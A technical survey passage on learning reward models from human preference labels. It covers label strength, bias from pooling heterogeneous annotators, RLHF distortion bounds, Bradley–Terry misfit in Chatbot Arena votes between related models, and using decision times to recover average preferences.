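Annotators can also say how much better one response is, which might help identify weak preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected such labels for more than 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

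Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used this dataset to test whether strong preferences from some annotators predict the choice of another. They set aside one annotator's label at a time and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all favoured the same response. They then averaged the strength of those annotators' labels and checked whether the held-out annotator agreed.

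| Average strength of the other labels | Held-out labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (above 1.5, below 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between high and low strength is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.98 to 4.32. A larger partition of the data gave a difference of 4.2 points.

The dataset's filtering explains both 100% figures. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest labels on each pair, and removed the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. A pair can contain both −1 and +1 under this rule, since they are two points apart, but its third label must also be −1 or +1. The three annotators can therefore disagree about the direction only if they all chose "slightly better". The middle and high groups couldn't contain a disagreement, whatever the annotators originally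 thought.

The audit's totals support this explanation. Its 7,165 held-out labels came from 2,467 pairs. If each pair had three labels, then 2,349 pairs were unanimous and contributed three cases each, while 118 had one dissenter and contributed one case each. The low group contains exactly 118 disagreements. In about 1,750 of that group's cases, both other labels were "slightly better", so the held-out annotator disagreed in about 7% of the cases where disagreement was possible.

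A fair test would need the labels from before filtering. Filtering may also explain much of HelpSteer3's very high agreement between annotators, a weighted kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues credit that agreement to filtering, careful recruitment and quality control. Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 0.27 for the unfiltered labels in MultiPref and 0.39 for those in HelpSteer2.

Khorasani and colleagues give other reasons for caution about their result. The 100% figures apply only where the remaining annotators agree and don't imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. The audit also doesn't establish that the labels are equally spaced, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" may not represent the same change in utility as the step from "better" to "much better". Nor does it show calibration, which would let a developer convert "much better" into a probability. A stronger label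 could reflect a larger utility gap or less noise, and the audit doesn't distinguish between the two.

How annotators use the scale may also depend on who trained them. Labels for general, science and coding prompts clustered around "better" in either direction, while labels for multilingual prompts clustered near the middle. Different companies managed the two groups of annotators. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have encouraged stronger judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who assumed that both groups used the scale the same way could mistake the effect of a company's instructions for a difference in utility.

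### When pooling reverses the average

Pooling people with different tastes can give the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, illustrate this with two groups. Suppose 70% of people have a utility gap of +1 in favour of A, 30% have a gap of −3, and everyone has λ = 1. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. But the share of people who choose A is

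0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A pooled logit fit therefore gives A a score advantage of log(0.526/0.474), or 0.10. If the minority's gap were −100 instead of −3, the average would fall to −29.3, but 51% of people would still choose A, because a stronger preference for B barely changes the labels of someone who already chooses B almost every time.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. Option A would satisfy someone who wants the majority's choice. Aouad and colleagues instead aim for the highest average utility, a standard they justify with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

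The calculation also relies on everyone having the same precision λ. The labels would be identical if the minority had λ = 3 and a gap of −1. The average gap would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so A would be better on average. Assuming a common λ means treating someone who chooses more consistently as someone who cares more, and we can't test that assumption with pairwise labels.

Aouad and colleagues describe the bias as a change in how much each person counts. They assume that a response's utility is a weighted sum of its features, with different weights for each person, and that feature differences between responses are normally distributed. The pooled fit then points in the same direction as a weighted average of everyone's utilities, where each person's weight is their average value of p_i(1 − p_i). This is the choice-noise term from the variance formula, so decisive people count for less.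 The term is 0.197 at a utility gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of −3.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a simple change to reward-model training. The standard loss depends on the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, but their sign estimator counts the labels that contradict the order of the scores and chooses the scores with the fewest contradictions.

This recovers the order of average utilities if people's tastes vary symmetrically. Let t be the average utility gap between two responses, and let e be one person's deviation from it. The share choosing the first response is the average of σ(t + e). When t is zero and every deviation e is as common as −e, the share is exactly one half, because σ(e) and σ(−e) add up to 1. Raising t makes everyone more likely to choose the first response. The majority therefore favours the response with the higher average utility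 on every pair, and ordering responses by average utility contradicts as few labels as possible. (Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry assumption for each response separately, but the proof needs it for the gap between two responses.)

The standard loss can fail even under symmetry. In one example, half the people give two features weights of 2 and −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1, so the average weights are 1 and 0. The half with the larger weights makes more decisive choices, so the pooled fit gives it less influence. With independent, normally distributed feature differences, the fitted weight on the second feature is about 23% of the weight on the first, rather than zero.

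The sign estimator would not correct the 70/30 example. The deviations from the average gap of −0.2 are not symmetric, at +1.2 for 70% of people and −2.8 for the other 30%. The estimator favours A because 53% of labels do. It follows the majority on every pair where it can, so it cannot protect a small group with intense preferences.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people. They gave a language model survey answers from 200 real people and asked it to estimate how likely each person was to prefer one response over another, for 43,834 pairs. They fitted utilities to these estimates, treated those utilities as the truth, and used them to generate labels with logit noise. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. The angle between the estimated and true average feature weights was 63° with the standard loss and 41° with the sign estimator. The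 share of pairs ordered differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between people twelvefold, the shares were 18% and 11%.

The method therefore tolerated some asymmetry in this simulation, but every simulated person had the same λ and followed the logit rule exactly, so results with real annotators could differ. The estimator also needs a lot of data. Its theoretical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times at the usual square-root rate. Standard training methods can't minimise the count of contradictions directly, so the researchers replace it with a smooth curve that they gradually sharpen during training.

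### How much average utility can training lose?

No method can recover average utility for every possible population from one anonymous comparison per person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the unavoidable loss. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that the number of labels is unlimited and that each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and follows the logit rule with a common λ.

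They prove that, when there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) × (1 + exp(−λ)) / (1 − exp(−λ))

For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion is at most the square of this number. The table gives both bounds.

| λ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF, no penalty |
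|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5.0 | 25 |

The worst case gets worse as annotators become more precise. When λ is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the possible utility gaps, so the vote share is roughly linear in the average gap. The vote share then reflects how much people care, because those with small gaps make more mistakes. When λ is large, the curve flattens at large gaps, and a person with a gap of 0.8 votes almost exactly like one with a gap of 1.

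The proof uses a population in which a few people's strong preferences offset many people's weak ones. With λ = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 97.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. A then wins about half its comparisons, because the small group almost always chooses it and the large group slightly favours the alternatives. The alternatives also split evenly against each other, so every label is about equally likely to go either way and no method can identify A from the labels. Yet A's average utility is about 0.025, while each alternative's is about 0.01, which gives the ratio of 2.5.

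The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make RLHF's distortion much larger. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, in which almost all comparisons involve C but the starting model almost never writes it. Most people value C at 1, A at 1/λ and B at 0, while a tiny minority values B at 1 and the others at 0. If the minority is the right size, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. The penalty keeps the trained model from producing C often, so training shifts it towards B, whose average utility is lower than A's by a factor that grows exponentially with λ. If developers choose which responses to compare in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed λ.

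An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids the extra loss. It searches for a language model whose responses do at least as well in pairwise votes as those of any other permitted model, instead of fitting a single score to each response. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion matches the lowest guarantee in the table, with or without the penalty.

These bounds describe worst cases, so they don't predict the loss on an ordinary dataset. Applying them would also require knowing λ on a scale where everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, and preference labels don't provide that scale. The bounds do show that cleaner labels don't guarantee higher average utility when people disagree.

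### Identifying hidden groups

If developers could identify groups with different tastes, they could estimate utilities for each group before combining them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit Qin and others with showing that pairwise labels cannot identify hidden annotator types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Raheja and Pochhi give no proof or precise conditions, but simple examples show what the result depends on.

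Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between responses A, B and C. In a second population, half the people have scaled utilities of 3, 0 and −3 for A, B and C, and the other half have −3, 0 and 3. Both populations split 50/50 on every pair. If each person gives only one pairwise label, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations.

Choices among all three responses can distinguish the two populations. Under the logit rule, annotators in the indifferent population choose each response a third of the time. In the population with two groups, annotators choose B only 5% of the time, because it is everyone's second favourite.

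Three-way choices are not always enough, however. Suppose a third population has six equally large groups, one for each way of assigning the utilities 3, 0 and −3 to the three responses. By symmetry, all six rankings are equally common, as they are when everyone is indifferent. Even with one complete ranking from each person, an analyst can't tell these two populations apart without further assumptions, such as a limit on the number of groups.

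Such assumptions can sometimes make pairwise labels sufficient too. In the coffee simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, a model separated two groups using anonymous pairwise labels, but only after the researchers had set the number of groups to two.

Linking several labels to the same annotator makes the problem easier. In the population with two opposed groups, the chance that one person chooses A over B and also B over C is 45%, compared with 25% if everyone is indifferent. These are still pairwise labels, so the claim that pairwise labels cannot identify types holds only if each annotator gives very few labels or the dataset doesn't link them. As Gölz and colleagues point out, enough comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. Decision times may also help, since people with strong but opposite preferences should both choose quickly.

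Sorting annotators into groups is still difficult when only a few labels are linked to each person. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, each sampled person labelled five pairs. A two-group model estimated average utility better than the standard pooled fit, but models with three or five groups did worse than the two-group model. The sign estimator, which ignored who gave each label, did better than all of them.

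## Large collections of chatbot votes

Analysts can test the product rule on votes from Chatbot Arena, but not on most training datasets, which have too few labels per pair and too few chains of pairs. A visitor to this public website writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. The answers are new each time but the same models recur, so analysts can treat the models as the items that people compare and pool votes across prompts. Some pairs of models then have thousands of votes and many opponents in common.

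The Arena leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Analysts can use two models' scores to calculate how often one should beat the other, then compare that rate with the actual votes between them.

### One test for all the scores

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether any set of Bradley–Terry scores could explain a sample of 57,477 Arena votes. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes) and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. The Bradley–Terry model has 31 free scores, so it places 43 independent constraints on the 74 log odds.

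Xing fitted scores as closely as possible to the 74 observed log odds. The scores left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained, and this remainder consists of loops like those in the theory section. In 2,000 datasets simulated from the fitted scores, sampling error alone produced 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The test therefore rejects the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes a logit curve, and a single score with a differently shaped curve would also leave loops in the log odds.

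The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and Xing's rough correction for sampling error reduces this to 0.0013. Counting ties as half wins weakens the result to a p-value of 0.06.

Individual loops are less informative because chance can produce them when win rates are close to 50%. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) found a loop in Arena votes on a vision task, where Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp still beat every other model.

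### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for a specific pattern in the misfit. They gave each model i a score sᵢ and allowed votes between related models to follow the score gap more or less closely than other votes:

logit P(i over j) = k(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here logit means log odds, and k is 1 for unrelated models. The multiplier k serves the same function as the precision λ but can differ between kinds of pairs of models. If k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

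A separate multiplier k for every pair would make the model almost impossible to refute. Xing proves that, with such multipliers, any scores that rank the winner of each pair higher can fit the same votes. Bakshi and colleagues therefore used only three multipliers and sorted the pairs by model family before looking at any votes. Their main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs.

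| Relation between the two models | Pairs in 2024 data | k, 2024 data (95% interval) | k, 2025 data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Other models from the same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, for example, are two sizes of the same model. The larger one won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against other models imply a share of 60.3%. The standard error of the observed share is only about half a percentage point.

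The pattern also appears without fitting k. For each pair, the researchers compared the direct log odds with the log odds implied by results against shared opponents. Under the product rule, the slope between the two should be 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

The 2025 data cover 53 newer models but have only a thirteenth as many votes. The estimates are in the same direction, and a joint test with a lower cutoff for votes per pair rejects plain Bradley–Terry scores (p = 0.004). Most of the intervals for individual relations include 1 or come close to it, so this replication is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

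Launch timing could have produced a false effect, because Arena often shows new models in their first weeks, frequently against their predecessors, and both voters and models change over time. But giving every model a new score each week barely changed the multipliers, which were then 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so sharing a launch period doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect.

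### How ties change the estimated noise

The logit rule for two options has no place for ties, which make up 35% of votes between unrelated models. An analyst can drop them, count each as half a win for both models, or model them as a third outcome. Bakshi and colleagues use a model that Davidson proposed in 1970. If d is the scaled gap between the models, the probabilities of the three outcomes are proportional to

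- exp(d/2) for a win by the first model;
- exp(−d/2) for a win by the second;
- ν for a tie.

Dividing the first by the second gives odds of exp(d), so the decisive votes still follow the logit rule. Raising ν adds ties without changing how the decisive votes split.

In a threshold model, the voter perceives the gap d between the two models with some noise and calls a tie unless the perceived gap is larger than a threshold τ in either direction. With logistic noise, the first model wins with probability σ(d − τ) and the second with probability σ(−d − τ). Dropping the ties removes the votes in which the voter saw little difference, which makes the remaining votes more lopsided.

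Suppose the first model wins 45.5% of votes, the second wins 19.5%, and 35% are ties. The same votes give quite different estimates of d:

| Treatment of ties | Estimated scaled gap d |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.85 |
| Davidson's model | 0.85 |
| Threshold model | 0.62 |
| Count them as half wins | 0.53 |

An analyst who knew the true gap would therefore estimate a precision 60% higher by dropping ties than by counting them as half wins.

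The choice also affects comparisons between kinds of pair because related models tie more often. Versions tie 44% of the time and sizes 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. Counting ties as half wins pulls every pair towards 50/50, especially where ties are common. For close pairs, this shrinks the versions' log odds relative to those of unrelated pairs by a factor of about (1 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.35), or 0.86. That alone would reduce the versions' multiplier from 1.37 to about 1.18, close to the 1.19 that Bakshi and colleagues report with half wins. The other two multipliers fall to 1.10 and 1.06.

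With Davidson's model, the multipliers are 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13 if all ties count, and 1.43, 1.26 and 1.14 if votes that both answers are bad don't count as ties. The first set differs from the main results because the fit also uses ties to estimate gaps, and ties become rarer as d grows. The effect for versions depends on the tie rule, while the other two barely change in Davidson's model.

A threshold model might explain both the extra ties and the lopsided decisive votes. With less noise, the difference voters perceive usually stays close to the true gap. They then call more ties when the gap is below the threshold and rarely pick the worse model when it is above. In a rough calculation that treats all gaps as small, raising precision by 29% increases the tie rate from 35% to 44% and makes the decisive votes look 1.37 times as precise, close to the observed figures for versions. Bakshi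 and colleagues leave this kind of model for later work.

### Near-copies and correlated noise

Their proposed explanation goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, who criticised Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example about music recordings. Suppose A and B are recordings of the same piece, A sounds slightly clearer, and C is a recording of a different piece. People comparing either A or B with C choose mostly by musical taste, so A might beat C 51% of the time and B might beat C 50% of the time. The product rule then implies that A beats B 51% of the time. But A and B differ only in sound quality, so nearly everyone will choose A. Later writers retold the example with a red bus and a blue bus.

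Correlated disturbances in a random utility model produce this similarity effect. The derivation of the logit rule assumed independent disturbances, but whatever makes a voter overrate one version of a model in a given vote probably makes them overrate the other version too. If both disturbances have variance v and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2v(1 − ρ). The shared part cancels, so the same gap in value stands out against less noise. With normal disturbances, the multiplier relative to unrelated pairs with correlation ρ₀ is

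k = √[(1 − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ)]

If the disturbances of unrelated models are uncorrelated, multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. These correlations are approximate because the formula uses normal disturbances and the fitted curve is logistic. They would be higher if unrelated models also share some noise, which is likely because their training data overlaps.

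Measurements of the answers give this explanation some support. In the 2025 data, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and family labels added almost nothing to the fit once this similarity was included. In a 2024 dataset that includes the answers, similarity in formatting was the best single predictor, but family labels still added information. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both years. Models with a common origin also share many things that the researchers didn't measure, so the text may not be the cause.

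### Voters and prompts that differ

Differences between voters can produce the same pattern even if nobody's noise is correlated. Suppose models A and B share a chatty style that C lacks. Apart from style, A is worth 0.5, B −0.5 and C 0. Half the voters like the style and add 2 to the value of both A and B, and the other half subtract 2. Each voter follows the logit rule exactly with λ = 1.

The style cancels when voters compare A with B, so A wins 73% of the time. Against C, the pooled shares are

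- A over C: (σ(2.5) + σ(−1.5))/2 = 55%;
- B over C: (σ(1.5) + σ(−2.5))/2 = 45%.

The product rule then implies that A beats B only 61% of the time. An analyst would conclude that votes between A and B are more than twice as precise as the others, although every voter has the same precision on every pair.

Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena data cannot distinguish this explanation from correlated noise within a single vote. Many votes from one person could distinguish them, because each voter's own choices satisfy the product rule in the example but would violate it if the noise were correlated.

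Prompts can have the same effect as voters. If A and B are both good at programming and bad at poetry, their shared strengths cancel when they are compared with each other but not when either is compared with C. To test this, the researchers sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic. In the 2025 data, this raised the multipliers to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. Differences between broad topics therefore don't explain the effect, but two prompts within a topic can still favour different models.

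### Limited attention

Xing gives another reason for precision to vary between pairs. In a theory called rational inattention, people decide how much effort to spend on a choice before making it. They maximise the expected value of the choice minus κ times the amount of information they take in, where κ is the cost of information. Their log odds then take the form

log odds = η + β × gap, with β = 1/κ

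where η is the tendency to choose one option by default. Xing allows β and η to vary by pair and lets η include the influence of order and formatting. This β multiplies the gap as λ does.

In quantal response models, annotators may struggle to pick the better of two answers because the answers are close in value or because the difference is hard to see. If two answers differ in value by 0.2 and β = 1, the better one wins 55% of the time. It also wins 55% of the time if the difference is 2 but β = 0.1, perhaps because one answer reads well but contains an error that takes half an hour to find. A reward model treats both pairs as near-ties. According to Xing's lower bound, identifying the better answer in either pair with a 5% chance of error takes at least 81 labels, and halving β roughly quadruples that number. More labels of the same kind wouldn't show whether the difference was small or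 hard to see, though giving annotators more time or a fact-checking tool might.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. Voters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's flaws are obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. The majority is right on every pair, but if all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B above A and predict that B beats A 53% of the time.

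Bakshi and colleagues found that the multiplier k is above 1 for related models. They argue that limited attention predicts the opposite, because near-copies should be hard to tell apart, which would put k below 1. The main analysis excludes ties, so it might miss voters who noticed no difference. Counting ties as half wins lowers the multipliers, but they stay above 1.

This result contradicts the assumption that near-copies are hard to compare, but it is consistent with Xing's formula, which allows any β for any pair. When two answers are nearly identical, the remaining difference may be easy to spot. Limited attention could still matter for other pairs, especially those with errors that few voters check for.

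### Letting the curve vary

The multipliers keep the logit curve and change its steepness for some pairs. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, does the reverse by keeping one score per item and estimating the shape of the curve. The method alternates between two steps:

1. It fits the scores for a given curve, starting with the logit curve.
2. It orders the pairs by score gap and finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the gap grows. Wherever a larger gap comes with a lower win rate, it averages the neighbouring pairs until the decline disappears.

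The curve can be flat around a gap of zero, and then the model predicts an even split between items with slightly different scores. Using too many rounds overfits the data, so Yamasaki also ran comparisons with the number of rounds chosen by cross-validation.

In simulations, the true curve had heavier tails than the logit curve, so upsets between very unequal players were more common than the logit curve predicts. The isotonic model predicted win rates better than Bradley–Terry when there was very little data, because Bradley–Terry produced extreme scores and the isotonic model's flexible curve moderated the resulting predictions. It also did better with many players or many matches per pair, because the flexible curve could then correct the logit curve's wrong shape.

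Results from sport were similar. For football and baseball, with 20 and 30 teams, the isotonic model predicted better when only a small share of the pairings was available for training. For tennis, with 457 players, it predicted better over a wider range of shares, possibly because the logit curve was wrong. Yamasaki did not test the model on chatbot votes.

A flexible curve would not correct the odds between related chatbots, because any statistical model with one score per chatbot and one curve gives the same prediction for two pairs with the same score gap, whether or not the chatbots are related. A flexible curve would also leave the problem with ties, since Yamasaki counts draws as half wins.

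### What the correction changes

Bakshi and colleagues tested their correction on votes they had left out of the fit. Plain scores made the log odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and adding the three multipliers reduced this to about 4%. The full correction, which also lets related models tie more often, improved the average log loss over all votes by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of that improvement came from the tie adjustments.

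The multipliers may not transfer to new models. When the researchers applied the multipliers from the 2024 data, unchanged, to related models in the 2025 data, predictions of the winner improved by 0.00014 in log loss per decisive vote, with a 95% interval from −0.0029 to 0.0017. The test could not have detected a realistic gain, because related models typically differ by about half a unit of score, and at that difference a 10% increase in the log odds changes the win rate by about one percentage point.

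The leaderboard order barely changes either, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The effect matters more to a lab comparing a new version of a model with the old one. In simulations from the fitted model, around 260 decisive votes between the two versions were enough to estimate their win rate to within about three percentage points. Estimates from plain scores, based on votes against other opponents, stayed about 2.5 points off regardless of the number of votes.

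### From whole models to single answers

Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for reward models, because an Arena score summarises a model over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. If the result comes from pooling prompts that favour different models, a reward model could avoid the problem by scoring each answer in context. If it comes from correlated noise within a vote, the effect could be stronger in RLHF, where annotators often compare two answers from the same model. In that case, a reward model with precision fixed at 1 would overstate the gaps between those answers relative to other gaps.

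The researchers looked for the effect in three other human datasets. MultiPref allows a cleaner comparison than Arena because its creators chose how to pair its six models. The multiplier was 1.47 (interval 0.83 to 2.37) for the one pair of model sizes and 1.11 (0.93 to 1.31) for other models from the same lab, but both intervals include 1.

In PRISM, 1,396 people each rated up to four answers on one screen, which allows a more direct check for correlated noise. After the researchers adjusted for each model's average and spread of ratings, the correlation between two answers on the same screen was 0.50 for versions, 0.27 for sizes and 0.33 for other models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. With 0.14 as ρ₀, the formula for k gives multipliers of 1.31, 1.08 and 1.13, fairly close to those from Arena. Multipliers estimated from people's choices were similar, but their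 intervals were too wide to confirm the effect. Shared tastes could also produce these correlations, since a person who likes one chatty answer will probably like another.

PRISM also allows a test of Luce's axiom itself, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third changes. If Claude 2.0 and 2.1 appeal to the same people, adding one should draw choices mainly away from the other. The odds that people chose an unrelated model over one of the two were about 1.5 times as high when the other Claude model was also on the screen. No other group of related models showed a clear shift. Bakshi and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models as judges, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports transitivity failures in language models' choices, but neither result concerns human labels.

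The third dataset is the closest to reward modelling. It contains 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and the researchers estimated the quality of each individual summary. For two summaries from the same model, k was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), relative to comparisons between a human-written summary and a model's. But separate fits to the training and validation parts both gave lower values, 1.02 and 1.08. Among pairs of model-written summaries, k fell as the texts became more similar, the reverse of the Arena pattern. Bakshi and colleagues consider this test inconclusive.

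## Decision times

Labelling software can record how long each annotator takes to choose. People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so these times may help explain a split vote without anyone judging the same pair twice.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which grew out of Roger Ratcliff's 1978 work on memory, assumes that a person choosing between two responses accumulates evidence over time in a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for response A raises the total and evidence for response B lowers it. The person chooses A when the total reaches a barrier at +a, or B when it reaches −a. Over time t, the total changes by a normally distributed amount with mean μt and variance t. The drift μ is the utility gap, and the barrier a represents caution, since a higher barrier requires more evidence.

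The model gives formulas for both the choice and the average time:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

mean time = (a/μ) × tanh(aμ)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1. If the gap is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the logit choice rule with precision λ = 2a. Its randomness comes from noise in the evidence, so the rule does not require Gumbel disturbances. A more cautious person has a larger a and is therefore more precise.

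The two formulas are connected. When the person decides, the total is +a with probability P and −a otherwise, so it averages a(2P − 1). It also grows by μ per unit of time on average, so its average at the decision is μ times the mean time. Setting these equal gives

(2P − 1) / mean time = μ/a

Choices alone identify only the product of the barrier a and the gap μ. Timed choices also give the ratio μ/a, and multiplying this by the log odds, 2aμ, gives 2μ². Enough timed choices by one person on one pair would therefore identify the gap and the barrier separately. The gap is still measured relative to the noise, because someone with twice the gap, twice the barrier and twice the noise would make the same choices in the same times.

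### Fast and slow splits

Suppose a = 1 and time is in minutes, so that an indifferent annotator takes one minute on average. Two groups of annotators both split 60/40 in favour of A:

- In a nearly indifferent group, everyone has a gap of 0.2. Each person chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or 60%, and takes tanh(0.2)/0.2 = 0.99 minutes on average, which is 59 seconds.
- In a group with opposed tastes, 60% of people have a gap of +3 and 40% have a gap of −3. Almost everyone chooses their favourite, so A again gets 60%, but the mean time is tanh(3)/3 = 0.33 minutes, or 20 seconds.

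When annotators' votes are split, slow decisions suggest near-indifference, while fast decisions suggest strong, opposed preferences. The average gap is 0.2 in the slow group and 0.6 in the fast group, but a logit model fitted to the votes would estimate 0.2 for both.

In the model, one person's errors take as long on average as their correct choices. So if 60 annotators choose A and the 40 who choose B are much faster, the annotators probably don't all share the same gap and barrier.

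Careless clicking could also explain why annotators split quickly between two responses. If 80% of annotators click at random within a few seconds, their decision times look like those of people with strong preferences. Giving the same annotators the same comparisons again would distinguish random clicking from strong preferences.

### How much a time adds to a label

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turned the identity into an estimator. They score each choice as +1 or −1, divide the average choice for each pair of options by the average decision time, and fit utilities to these ratios by linear regression. In simulations based on three real datasets, using decision times reduced errors in identifying a person's favourite option within a fixed time budget.

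This method needs several choices on the same pair, which most preference datasets lack. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the repeats by first training one model to predict the mean time for each pair and another to make a rough estimate of the gap. If t is the predicted time, r₀ the rough gap, Y the choice (+1 or −1) and T the recorded decision time, they choose the final gap r to minimise the average of

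(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

The middle term corrects for errors in the predicted time. Without it, a prediction 20% too high would make the fitted gap about 17% too small. The term makes the error in the gap proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀, so if r₀ is also 30% too small, the gap is only about 5% too small. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the method learns as quickly as if the true mean times were known.

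The benefit depends heavily on the gap. The table applies their large-sample formulas to a dataset in which every pair has the same gap, with a = 1.

| Chance of choosing the better response | Mean decision time | Labels without times that match one label with a time |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

When nearly all annotators choose the same response, their choices barely distinguish a large utility gap from a very large one, but their decision times still do. On close pairs, decision times add almost nothing to the estimate of a utility gap shared by all annotators. They could still help a developer recognise opposed tastes, since people with strong tastes have large individual gaps and tend to decide quickly even when the vote is close.

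These gains assume that decision times follow the model exactly. Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the times in their experiments. For a test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences between generated images, they treated an existing scoring model as the truth and used it to simulate both the choices and the times. Their method had lower error than training on choices alone, but the experiment could not show whether real annotators' times carry the same information.

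### Average preferences from anonymous labels

Sawarni and colleagues also assume that everyone shares one reward function. When tastes differ, dividing the pooled vote by the pooled time can give the wrong answer. In the earlier 70/30 population, with gaps of +1 and −3 and a = 0.5 (λ = 1), the average gap is −0.2, but the pooled calculation gives +0.13.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice according to its response time before averaging. They derive the only smooth weighting function for which a person's weighted choice has mean μ for every value of μ. Averaging the weighted choices across people then gives the average gap, even if each person is anonymous and labels only one pair.

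With a = 1 and time in minutes, the weights fall quickly:

- 4.0 for a choice made in 12 seconds;
- 1.0 for 30 seconds;
- 0.16 for one minute;
- 0.004 for two minutes.

In the 70/30 population, the weights average 2.2 for the majority group and 3.3 for the minority. The weighted choices therefore average 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which is correct.

The weights depend on the barrier, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest decisions, because a person with a high barrier almost never decides very quickly. If L(s) is the average of exp(−s × time) over all labels, then −log L(s)/√(2s) approaches the barrier as s grows. Their preferred version combines L(s) and L(4s) to cancel most of the remaining bias. They prove that the estimated barrier and average preference converge to the true values if all annotators share one barrier and their gaps are bounded.

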